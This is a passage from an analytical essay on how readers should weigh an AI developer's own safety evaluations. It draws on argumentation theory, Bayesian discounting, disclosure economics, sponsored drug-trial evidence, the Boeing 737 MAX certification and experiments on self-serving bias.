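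Hitchcock concludes that an allegation of bias can be a legitimate reason for caution. He agrees with the textbooks that treating the allegation as proof that a claim is false would be a mistake, but he thinks people don't really make this mistake. This last point is the weakest part of his case, because he relies on a few examples and reads them generously, and Barker accepted the milder reading only after Hitchcock had offered it to him. Even if Hitchcock is wrong about how people argue, the reader of the system card can be cautious without making the mistake herself.

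### Arguments and testimony

Being cautious could mean reading the argument more closely, or giving up on the argument and judging the person. The philosopher Christopher Johnson defended the second course in *Reconsidering the Ad Hominem* (2009). He argued that people often have to decide before they have had time to study a question, and sometimes can't understand it at all. When the facts available to them don't settle the matter, they can reasonably ask which of the people arguing has the better intellectual character. He thought moral virtues could count too, and even tastes and hobbies, as far as these suggest intellectual virtues.

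Gary Jason (2011) defended the textbook view against Johnson in *Does Virtue Epistemology Provide a Better Account of the Ad Hominem Argument?* One of Johnson's cases concerns an official who must choose between two equally qualified scientists, one cautious and traditional, the other radical and creative. Jason makes the official a US senator who took a single science course at college and has to vote on a carbon tax. He argues that if she can't follow the scientists' arguments, she also can't tell whether the problem calls for caution or creativity, so she should call more experts. He cites the psychologist Ilan Yaniv, who found that averaging three to six opinions can provide most of the accuracy gained from averaging a larger number.

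This advice works well against ignorance but less well against bias. Yaniv divides an expert's estimate into the truth, a random error, and a constant tendency to guess too high or too low. Averaging shrinks the random errors because they partly cancel out, but if all the experts lean the same way, the average does too. Six scientists from six coal companies would give the senator a steadier answer than one of them would, but it would have the same slant. Jason does tell her to choose experts from many different institutions. The equivalent for an AI model would be to consult people outside the company that developed it, since the company's own teams all have the same employer.

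Jason's main objection is that Johnson confuses arguing with testifying. Someone who testifies asks to be believed on her own word, because she saw the event or is an expert, so her honesty, competence and biases are all relevant. Someone who argues offers reasons that the listener can examine. Jason imagines Sue, the owner of a highway construction firm, who argues that a new freeway would reduce congestion. She hopes to win the contract, but traffic engineers can study whether the freeway would reduce congestion without knowing her motives. Jason would not accept a used-car salesman's assurance that this is the car for him, but he would look at the reasons the salesman gives, such as the mileage and the list price. And if an eight-year-old corrected his election forecast by quoting two recent polls, he would look up the polls.

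In most cases, whether to count a source's interest against it depends on whether the source offers an argument or testimony. Readers who can check the steps of an argument don't have to trust its author, but testimony is only as reliable as the person who gives it. In a system card, published test records support an argument, while the company's confidence in its safeguards is testimony. A company can turn some of its testimony into argument by publishing what it relied on. *Confidence in Argument* (2006) points out that facts about the person arguing matter less in assessing an argument when that person has cited a source for the premises.

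But whether a reader can check an argument depends partly on the reader. Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) is a blogger's account of why he stopped trying to evaluate unorthodox theories of ancient history. If someone gave him a good argument that historians had misunderstood the Early Bronze Age, he would agree that it made complete sense and refuse to change his mind. He defends this as correct reasoning, because if false arguments in a field sound just as convincing to him as true ones, his finding one convincing is no evidence that it is true. Most readers of a technical appendix on biological weapons are in his position. They can read the company's argument but can't check it, so they can treat it only as testimony, and the company's interest is relevant again.

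Johnson is right about this much, and Jason partly agrees. Jason says that a person without the time or ability to examine an argument is only deciding whether to take someone's word, and ought to be honest with himself about that. He worries that people will use lack of time as an excuse whenever they meet a good argument for a conclusion they dislike. People do this, but a reader can guard against it by asking whether specialists with no stake in the model have examined the company's records. If they have and found nothing wrong, her inability to follow the appendix is no longer a reason to distrust it.

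Jason does not discuss a further difficulty, which is that a seller can mislead by omission. Everything the used-car salesman said about the mileage and the list price may be true, and the buyer may have checked it all, but the salesman may not have mentioned that the car spent a week under water. Leaving out a fact cannot spoil a mathematical proof, because the conclusion follows from the premises whatever else is true, but one further fact can overturn an argument from evidence. So the seller's interest matters even when the buyer can check every statement he makes, because checking those statements does not reveal what he left out.

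### Putting a number on the discount

If an interest can fairly count against a source, the reader still needs to know by how much. Argumentation theorists usually test an appeal to an expert with a list of critical questions, including whether the expert is biased. Hahn and Hornikx (2016), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, object that such lists have no natural end and do not show how an answer should affect the conclusion. They discuss Carneades, a computer model of argument by Thomas Gordon and colleagues, in which the user must in the end either accept a claim or not. Bias is a matter of degree, but the degree does not affect the result.

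Carneades also requires anyone who doubts an expert's reliability to produce evidence against her. Gordon and colleagues reason that finding one instance of unreliable conduct is easier than proving there has never been any, and they appeal to the general principle that the side with better access to the evidence should have to produce it. For a developer's safety evaluation, the same principle would put most of the burden on the company, which holds the test records.

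Ulrike Hahn and Jos Hornikx propose adding probability to the critical questions. They build on an idea from Richard Whately's nineteenth-century logic, that an expert's assertion is a sign that the thing asserted is true. The strength of a sign depends on its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the sign if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. In their example, crowds of people carrying cameras are a sign that London is a tourist destination, because such crowds are much more common in tourist cities than elsewhere. Cars with four wheels are equally common in both, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and seeing them is not evidence either way.

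Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, takes a simple form when one uses odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks, before seeing any report, that a new model has an 80% chance of being safe, or odds of 4 to 1. A disinterested tester calls 95% of safe models safe and says the same of 10% of unsafe ones. When this tester says "safe", the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5. The reader's odds rise to 38 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

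Now suppose the tester has an interest in the answer. It calls 99% of safe models safe, but also half of the unsafe ones, perhaps because it stops looking for problems too early. A "safe" verdict from this tester has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.50, or 1.98, and raises her belief that the model is safe to only about 89%. Her belief that the model is dangerous starts at 20%, and the same calculation gives its new value after either tester says "unsafe".

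| Tester | Calls a safe model "safe" | Calls an unsafe model "safe" | Belief in safety after "safe" | Belief in danger after "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 95% | 10% | 97% | 82% |
| Interested | 99% | 50% | 89% | 93% |

A "safe" verdict from an interested tester is still weak evidence that the model is safe. The discount moves the reader's belief from 97% back towards her initial 80%. Even if the company called every model safe, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and her belief would stay at 80%. It could fall below 80% only if the company were more likely to say "safe" about a dangerous model than about a safe one. That could happen if, for example, the company issues reassurances mainly when something has gone wrong, but a critic would need evidence of that habit beyond the company's wish to sell the model.

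An adverse verdict from the interested tester counts for more than one from the disinterested tester, because the interested tester hardly ever calls a safe model unsafe. For example, if 800 of 1,000 models are safe and 200 are not, the disinterested tester calls 220 unsafe, including 40 false alarms, so about 82% of its adverse verdicts are correct. The interested tester calls only 108 unsafe, including 8 false alarms, so about 93% are correct. The interested tester is still much worse overall, since it passes 100 unsafe models and the disinterested tester passes only 20.

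The calculation assumes that an "unsafe" verdict hurts the company. If the company could gain from sounding alarmed, and so called 10% of safe models unsafe, an "unsafe" verdict would raise the estimated probability that a model is unsafe to only about 56%.

All these percentages are illustrative, and the size of the discount depends heavily on the share of unsafe models that the interested tester passes. If that share were 20% instead of 50%, a "safe" verdict from that tester would raise the reader's belief that the model is safe to 95%, and few readers would care about the difference between that and the disinterested tester's 97%. Other industries have produced a good deal of evidence on how far money shifts such a figure. The discount also depends on what the reader believed at the start. If she had thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a "safe" verdict would raise her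 belief to 90% if it came from the disinterested tester but only 66% if it came from the interested one, so the company's interest matters most to people who have not yet made up their minds.

The probabilistic approach has the advantage of considering what someone says together with who says it. Hahn, Harris and Corner note in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional ways of evaluating arguments leave out the source's reliability, although it seems obviously important. But probability cannot supply the inputs, so two readers who disagree about how often companies pass dangerous models will reach different conclusions even if both calculate correctly.

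### Showing one test out of five

A tester can also mislead without saying anything false. Suppose a safe model passes a test 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. If a company runs one such test and publishes the result whatever it is, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5. A reader who was 80% confident that the model was safe should now be about 95% confident.

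Suppose instead that the company runs five independent tests and publishes one pass. It can do this if the model passes any of the five, which a safe model almost certainly will. An unsafe model fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it passes at least one about 67% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to about 1.5, and the reader's confidence that the model is safe should rise only from 80% to about 86%. The published pass is genuine, and an outsider who repeated that test might well get the same result.

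If the company could choose from ten tests, the ratio would be about 1.1 and the pass would provide almost no evidence. Choosing weakens the evidence less when the tests are very similar, because a model that passes one will usually pass the others.

Publishing all five results would give the reader far more evidence. Five passes would have a likelihood ratio of over 1,800. Three passes and two failures would have a ratio of about 1.4. A company that reported this mixed record would therefore give her about as much reason for confidence as one that published a single pass and hid the other four results. One pass and four failures would leave her almost certain that the model was unsafe.

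She usually does not know how many tests the company ran. If she thinks it equally likely that the company ran one or five, a single published pass has a ratio of about 2.2, and she should end up at about 90%. Part of the discount therefore comes from her uncertainty about the number of tests, which the company could remove by disclosing the number, if she could verify it.

### What silence reveals

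In theory, companies with good results would disclose them, and so expose the companies that don't. The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out this idea in 1981. It is known as the unravelling result.

Suppose many companies each have a certified safety score for their model, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A company can show its certificate or keep quiet, but it cannot forge one. If all of them kept quiet, customers would assume an average score of 50, so every company above 50 would do better to show its certificate. Customers would then know that the silent companies scored between 0 and 50, and would assume 25. Companies above 25 would then disclose too, which would lower the average of the rest to 12.5, and so on. In the end every company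 except the worst discloses, and customers assume that a silent company has a bad score. This requires neither trust in the companies nor a law compelling disclosure, because customers know that a self-interested company would show a good score if it had one.

The argument assumes that companies have the information and that customers know they have it. It also assumes that disclosure costs little and can't be faked, and that everyone agrees on which results are good. Finally, customers must be suspicious enough to assume the worst when a company leaves out a result, which takes some effort if the card is a hundred pages long and the missing test would have filled half a page.

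The assumption about what customers know causes the most trouble for safety testing. If half of the companies never ran the test, a silent company may have nothing to hide, so customers cannot assume the worst of it. Out of every 100 companies, 50 are silent because they have no score, and their models would have averaged 50. Another 21 or so keep quiet because they scored below about 41, with an average of about 21. The silent group as a whole averages about 41, so customers assume that score for any silent company. A company that scored 5 gains a great deal from staying silent, and one that scored 40 still gains slightly, so the unravelling stops there.

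Readers can draw conclusions from a developer's unpublished tests only if they know the tests exist. If the company announced five named tests in advance and then published one, readers would rightly assume that the other four had gone badly. Without that announcement, four failed tests look the same to outsiders as four tests the company never thought of. Publishing the list beforehand would therefore restore much of the pressure to disclose that Grossman and Milgrom described, even without a promise to publish the results. A company might respond by leaving the most worrying tests off the list, but outsiders could at least see the omission and ask about it.

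### Opinions that nobody can verify

Unravelling works for certificates and test records, but it cannot work for an opinion, such as the view that determined users probably won't get past the safeguards. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed such statements in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, one party knows something and sends a message to another, who then makes a decision. Both know that they want somewhat different decisions. The message costs nothing to send and nobody can check it, so economists came to call it cheap talk.

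Suppose a model's true safety is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. A regulator wants to set the level of access equal to that number, so a model at 60 gets 60. The company always wants 10 more. If the regulator believed the company's exact figures, a company whose model was at 60 would claim 70. The regulator would learn to subtract 10, the company would then claim 80, and the figures would soon be useless as evidence of safety.

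The regulator can still believe a vaguer message, in which the company says only whether the figure is below or above 30. If it says "below", she permits 15, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", she permits 65. A company at exactly 30 would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Companies below 30 do better with 15, and those above 30 do better with 65. Each therefore tells the truth out of self-interest, but the regulator learns only which of two broad ranges the model is in. If the company wanted 25 points more than she did, she couldn't rely on even this message and would have to ignore whatever the company said.

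A financial interest affects the results in a system card differently from the opinions. A company cannot exaggerate a result that outsiders can verify, although it can hide one. It can exaggerate an opinion freely, so a sensible reader will treat the opinion as only a rough indication, or ignore it if the company's stake is large enough. Crawford and Sobel assume that the sender faces no penalty for misleading anyone. A developer might face one, in court or through lost customers, and its opinions deserve more weight the more it expects others to find out whether they were right.

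### How people weigh biased sources in experiments

In *Because Hitler did it!*, the psychologists Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) tested whether people's judgements follow these rules, using the argument that something must be bad because Adolf Hitler favoured it. In terms of probability, the argument's strength depends on how much more often he favoured bad things than good ones. In two experiments, the researchers asked participants to estimate the relevant probabilities, then calculated how convincing each person ought to find the argument. In a third, they supplied the frequencies. Participants' ratings were close to the calculated values in all three, although the researchers adjusted nothing to improve the fit.

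This shows that people can be consistent, but not that their estimates are right. Someone who wrongly believes that companies nearly always lie could still discount their reports consistently.

*Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* reports another experiment, which bears more directly on sources. Some Dutch theorists judge a personal attack by whether it breaks the rules of proper discussion, regardless of its value as evidence. The researchers measured how far such attacks changed people's beliefs, and found that people were extremely sensitive to whether the attack was relevant to the truth of the claim. They doubt that jurors could set this sensitivity aside in court.

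But people may notice that a conflict of interest is relevant and still give it the wrong weight. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, gave 439 American students, and later 199 adults from across the country, unfamiliar scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with a criticism, for instance that the researcher had been a paid consultant to the powder's manufacturer for over eight years, or that his study had no control group. Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale, and Barnes and colleagues calculated how much each kind of criticism lowered the rating.

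| Criticism | Fall among students | Fall among adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the study | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Degree from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Reputation for sloppiness | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The differences among the first four rows are too small to be statistically reliable. Participants lowered their ratings about as much for a consulting fee as for invented data. Fabrication should make a study worthless, but a paid consultant may have run a good one, so it is hard to see how both reactions could be right. Ralph Barnes and his colleagues expected the conflict of interest to matter less than a flaw in the study. The drops may be similar partly because of the rating scale. For one of the claims, people who saw no criticism gave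 an average rating of 3.03, close to the midpoint of 3.5, so there was little support for even a devastating criticism to remove.

Participants also seem to have cared too little about competence. A sloppy researcher is less likely to get the right answer, but the charge of sloppiness had hardly any effect. An AI company might be both sloppy and self-interested, and these results suggest that the public would respond mainly to the charge of self-interest.

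Doctors have more practice in reading sponsored research. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues gave 269 specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what the summary disclosed about its funding, a design described in *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the blog of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The doctors distinguished well between strong and weak trials, but they had less confidence in a trial, and were less willing to prescribe the drug, if a pharmaceutical company had funded the trial. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, a US government agency, according to a summary that NEJM published for clinicians.

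The doctors discounted even large, well-designed trials when industry had funded them. This worried Aaron Kesselheim and his co-authors, who thought that a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour (Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). An editorial in the same issue, *Believe the Data*, also deplored the doctors' attitude. But some discount seems reasonable even for a rigorous trial, because a reader can't tell from a summary of the published trial how many other trials the company ran. The doctors were wrong only if their discount was too large, and the experiment could not test that because the drugs did not exist.

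Dutch psychiatrists behaved differently. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) sent them a summary of a trial of "vinquerine", an imaginary drug for psychosis, and 395 completed the survey. Half of the versions disclosed that a drug company had funded the trial and employed one of its authors as a consultant. On a ten-point scale, the psychiatrists rated the credibility of these versions at 4.64 on average and the others at 4.76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet when asked whether a pharmaceutical company can influence a study's results, they agreed strongly, with an average of 8.0 out of 10.

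The psychiatrists did believe bad news more readily. Trials in which vinquerine did no better than an existing drug scored 5.10, against 4.29 for those in which it did better. If bad news is more credible when it comes from an interested tester, this gap should have been wider when a drug company had paid for the trial, because a company has no reason to invent a disappointing result. The researchers found no sign of such a difference. The psychiatrists apparently distrusted good news regardless of who reported it.

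The two groups of doctors may have differed because only the American doctors knew that the researchers were studying funding disclosures. The Dutch doctors had been told just that the study concerned how psychiatrists evaluate research, and they could easily have skimmed past a disclosure at the bottom of the page. A trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, likewise found no evidence that such statements had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions.

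Readers can overlook a critic's interests in the same way. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave short news articles to three Australian samples of 105 to 110 people each. In each article, one expert disputed another's finding. In some, the critic had something to gain, such as a scientist at a maker of weight-loss pills who questioned a rival result. The students in the first sample took this into account when deciding whether to believe the original finding. The other two samples, closer to the general public, largely ignored it, although the articles named the critic's employer in the same sentence as the criticism.

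## What happened in other industries when the seller tested the product?

Nobody has measured how often AI developers pass models that a disinterested tester would fail, but medical researchers have been measuring something close to it since the mid-1990s. Drug and medical device companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. Most trial reports name the funder, so researchers can compare results by who paid.

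### Drug and device trials

The standard comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review last updated in 2017 by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that each compared manufacturer-sponsored studies with studies that had other sponsors. Together the papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Lundh's team then calculated how much more often the manufacturer-sponsored studies had each feature the papers compared.

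| Feature of the study | Ratio, sponsored to other | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

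A ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies favoured the product if 50 out of 100 other studies did. The reviewers graded the evidence for this figure as moderate in quality, the evidence on conclusions as low, and the evidence on harms as very low.

The reviewers found no difference between the sponsored studies and the others on most ordinary measures of quality, including how researchers assigned patients to groups, how well they followed patients up, and whether they reported outcomes selectively. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, or keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is receiving which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. If 90 out of 100 other studies drew conclusions that matched their results, about 75 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

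Even a ratio of 1.27 can make a large difference to what a reader should believe. Suppose half of all new drugs are better than the treatment they are compared with, and independent trials favour 90% of the better drugs and 20% of the rest. Independent trials then favour 55 drugs out of 100, and sponsored trials, at 1.27 times that rate, favour about 70. If sponsored trials favour 95% of the better drugs, they must also favour about 45% of the rest to reach that total. A reader should then be 82% confident that a drug is better after a favourable independent trial, but only 68% confident after a favourable sponsored one.

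The same ratio could arise without bias if companies mainly sponsor trials of drugs that already look promising. If 71 out of 100 sponsored drugs really were better, sponsored trials that were exactly as accurate as independent ones would also favour about 70. The ratio alone cannot show which explanation is right, and both probably contribute.

Trials that compare two companies' drugs help a little in judging whether sponsors get favourable results because their drugs are better, since two rival drugs cannot each be better than the other. In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (2007), Lisa Bero and colleagues examined 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with other drugs. Results and conclusions tended to favour the sponsor's product. Better drugs alone can't easily explain this pattern, though a company might also refuse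 to pay for a comparison it expected to lose. It is even harder to find an innocent explanation for conclusions that overstate the results, because having a good drug is no reason to exaggerate its trial figures.

The gap can be much wider in some fields. Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results* describes an analysis of 546 registered trials of five common types of drug, including antidepressants and blood-pressure medicines. Industry was the main funder of 63% of them. Among trials with published results, 85% of industry-funded trials had favourable results, compared with half of government-funded trials. Governments may choose to test treatments that are less likely to work, so part of this gap could again have a cause other than bias.

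Some researchers have found no link between a trial's sponsor and its conclusion. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covers 67 trials of bacteria and related ingredients added to infant formula, and reports no significant association. But 80% of the industry trials (32 of 40) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 64% of the trials that declared other funding (7 of 11). The ratio is 1.26, close to Cochrane's figure for favourable results. With only 11 trials in one group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so the study is weak evidence either way.

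A blogger on a site hosted by PLOS, a scientific publisher, makes a more serious criticism of the Cochrane review, which is that it does not define sponsorship precisely or separate different amounts and types of support. A company that designs a trial, analyses the data and drafts the article has far more influence than one that donates the pills. The blogger knew of only one small study of donated medication, which had found no effect. The review's figure of 1.27 is therefore an average over many arrangements, and is probably too low for trials that the company ran itself.

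*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports a similar pattern in 409 more recent industry-sponsored trials. When industry was the only funder, 92% of the trials favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% when it shared the cost. Publishing the full protocol, the plan that researchers write before a trial, made no clear difference. Of the trials with a public protocol, 90% favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of those without one. The sample includes only highly cited trials, and doctors tend to cite successes, so 92% is not a reliable estimate for trials in general.

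### How a well-run study can still be tilted

Sponsored studies can pass the usual quality checks and still be biased towards the sponsor, because the checks mostly cover how researchers carried out a study rather than whether they asked a fair question. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several points at which a sponsor can influence the outcome, from the framing of the question to the "spin" in the conclusions.

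A company testing a new painkiller chooses the comparator, the treatment that the other group of patients will receive. A placebo is easier to beat than a good rival drug. If the company chooses the rival, it can give patients half the usual dose. Reviewers would still rate the trial highly if patients were assigned at random, nobody knew who was taking which drug, and every patient stayed to the end. But the trial would show only that the new drug works better than too little of the old one. The company could also make its drug look gentler by giving the rival at an unusually high dose, so that more patients in that group had side effects.

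The company also chooses which outcome to measure and when. A drug that relieves pain within an hour but wears off by the evening will look effective if researchers ask patients about their pain after an hour. Many trials measure a surrogate outcome, a laboratory reading that stands in for what patients care about. Of the 192 statin trials that Bero's team examined, 189 reported only surrogates, such as cholesterol levels, and did not measure heart attacks or deaths. Surrogates save years of waiting, and a company may choose them without meaning to mislead anyone, but a drug can improve a reading without helping the patient much.

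Then the company decides what to publish. It can run several trials and publish only the successes, or leave results out of a trial it does publish. Tijdink and colleagues mention Study 329, a company-sponsored trial of an antidepressant. A later reanalysis of the data uncovered serious side effects that the original article had not reported. Doctors could not have detected these omissions by reading the article more carefully.

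### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered commercial service in 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed Boeing's engineers and managers, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American agency that certifies aircraft.

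The FAA authorises some of an aircraft manufacturer's employees to confirm on its behalf that a new design meets the rules, so it does not check every part itself. Boeing employs the "authorized representatives" who act for the FAA on its aircraft. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that this arrangement is nearly universal in aircraft manufacturing. A practical justification is that the people who understand a new design best usually work for the manufacturer.

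The committee found that some of these employees had failed to pass on what they knew. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing, including that MCAS might activate repeatedly. Business Jet Traveler reports that nobody relayed the concerns to the FAA and that Boeing did not change the design adequately. Boeing also withheld a flight simulator result in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the situation as catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds.

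Boeing had strong commercial reasons to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. The House committee concluded that competition with Airbus's A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and hold to its production timetable, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots of older 737s needed simulator training to fly the new one. Regulators might have required that training if they had regarded MCAS as a major new system. Boeing assumed that pilots who had never heard of MCAS would cope if it went wrong.

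The FAA kept the final say, but this didn't protect passengers. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the recommendations of the agency's own specialists. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) quotes the investigators' view that the crashes did not result from any single failure or mismanaged event, so attributing them to the company's financial interest alone would be too simple.

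The majority party's staff wrote the report while investigating a disaster, so they were looking for faults. Investigators also examined the case only because the aircraft crashed. Companies have certified many aircraft under the same system without anything similar happening, so the 737 MAX can show how a financial interest may distort a safety judgement but not how often it does. Even so, someone at Boeing had already noticed the problem during testing, and the company failed to pass the warning on. A reader of an AI developer's system card might therefore trust the testers completely and still want to know who decided which of their findings to include.

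### Bias without dishonesty

Whoever decided not to send the FAA the simulator result presumably knew about it, but much of the bias in product testing may not involve a decision to withhold results. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which people with something to gain misjudged evidence that they were trying to judge correctly.

The experimenters gave pairs of participants 27 pages of testimony from a real court case in Texas, in which a motorcyclist was suing the driver of a car for $100,000 after an accident. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew they had read the same material. Before negotiating, each privately wrote down what a fair settlement would be and guessed what the judge had awarded. A guess close to the judge's figure earned a bonus. The two then tried to agree on a settlement, and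 delay cost them both money.

Participants had good reason to guess honestly, because they were paid for accuracy and the other side never saw their guesses. Yet in the first of these experiments, those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 higher, on average, than those playing the driver. Pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle.

In a further experiment, some participants learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, as in the original design, and others only afterwards. When participants knew their side before reading, the two sides' guesses differed by about $18,600 and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it afterwards, the difference was about $6,900 and only 6% failed to settle. Both groups had the same stake in the outcome by the time they guessed, so most of the bias must have arisen while people were reading, probably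 because they gave more weight to testimony that helped their own side.

Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got results "largely in line" with the original (*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, 2019). This gives the original result some support, which matters because psychologists have failed to reproduce many well-known findings of the 1990s.

Babcock and Loewenstein also studied experienced negotiators. They asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable with their own. Both sides use such comparisons to argue about pay. The average salary was about 2.4% higher in the districts the unions listed than in those the boards listed. Each side could defend every district on its list, and may well have believed in the list, but each list favored the side that wrote it. A drug company makes a similar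 choice when it picks a comparator.

Warning people about the bias did little good, because they tended to expect it in their opponent and not in themselves. Asking participants to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating worked better. The gap between the two sides' guesses fell from nearly $22,000 to under $5,000, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. The exercise made people consider the evidence against their own position, which is what critics of one-sidedness want them to do.

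The participants were mostly students bargaining over a few dollars, and nobody's career depended on the result. A safety tester at an AI company has more training and a professional duty to be accurate, but also far more money at stake. Like the participants who did worst, she knows which side she is on before she sees any evidence. If her company sets its thresholds before running the tests, she has less to interpret afterwards, but the same bias could still affect judgements such as whether the testers tried hard enough.

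### Whether disclosure helps

If people can be biased without knowing it, their promise to be objective is not enough. The usual remedy is to make them disclose their interest and leave the audience to correct for it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, whatever else it includes.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure as a remedy for conflicts of interest, using jars of coins. An estimator saw a jar briefly from a distance and guessed how much money it held, after an adviser who could examine the jar closely suggested a figure. The estimator earned more for an accurate guess. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Only half of the estimators whose advisers had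 this conflict of interest learned about it.

| Adviser's situation | Average advice | Estimators' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | $16.50 | $14.20 |
| Conflict, not disclosed | $20.20 | $16.80 |
| Conflict, disclosed | $24.20 | $18.10 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest gave higher figures than those without one, and advisers who had to disclose the conflict gave higher figures still. Estimators who knew about the conflict set their guesses about $6 below the advice on average, compared with about $3.40 for those who didn't know. But disclosure had raised the advice by $4, more than the extra discount of about $2.60. Estimators earned less when their advisers disclosed the conflict than when they kept it secret.

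The researchers offered two explanations for the advisers' behaviour and tested both in a later paper, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers may exaggerate strategically because they expect the audience to discount their advice. They may also feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the audience has been warned and can look after itself.

Other researchers have found that disclosure does reduce bias under some conditions. In experiments by Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt, it helped when estimators got feedback and advisers could gain or lose a reputation. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found that it helped when the audience could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to detect. The advisers knew the true value to within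 a narrow range, so any advice outside it was plainly a lie. By contrast, a doctor who prescribes too many opioids may sincerely think her patients need them, and nobody can easily prove otherwise.

Daylian Cain helped run the original experiments, so he has a stake in defending them, although the journal states that the authors had no conflicts of interest to disclose. Readers can still check his argument against the designs he describes, and it seems sound. Reputation and punishment can improve advice only if someone eventually finds out that it was bad.

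In *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), the economists Cary Deck and Dustin Tracy report a newer version with coin jars, in which advisers had reputations to protect. They too warn that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and suggest that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. They also review American state and federal laws that made drug companies disclose their payments to doctors. After a Massachusetts law, doctors wrote fewer prescriptions for several kinds of drug. Prescriptions fell for generic as well as branded drugs, so the change is hard to read simply as a reduction in bias. The federal law hardly changed the average payment, but companies began to pay larger sums to fewer doctors. Disclosure outside the laboratory therefore seems to have mixed effects.

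Researchers also often fail to disclose their conflicts of interest. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* covers 56 studies of surgical mesh. In 47 of them, at least one American doctor among the authors had an undeclared conflict. Most of the undeclared sums were small, with a median of $158, compared with $18,678 for authors who had declared their payments.

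Readers already know that an AI developer sells its own model, so formally disclosing this would probably change neither the developer's behaviour nor theirs. Details that readers could not guess would be more useful, such as whether the staff who made the safety judgement held shares, or whether the company would have lost a contract because of a delay. The coin-jar experiments suggest that, even with such details, readers would have trouble judging how much to discount the evaluation.

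### When readers discount too much

The estimators in these experiments discounted too little, but the doctors in the experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues may have discounted too much. They distrusted industry-funded trials of imaginary drugs even when the trials were rigorous.

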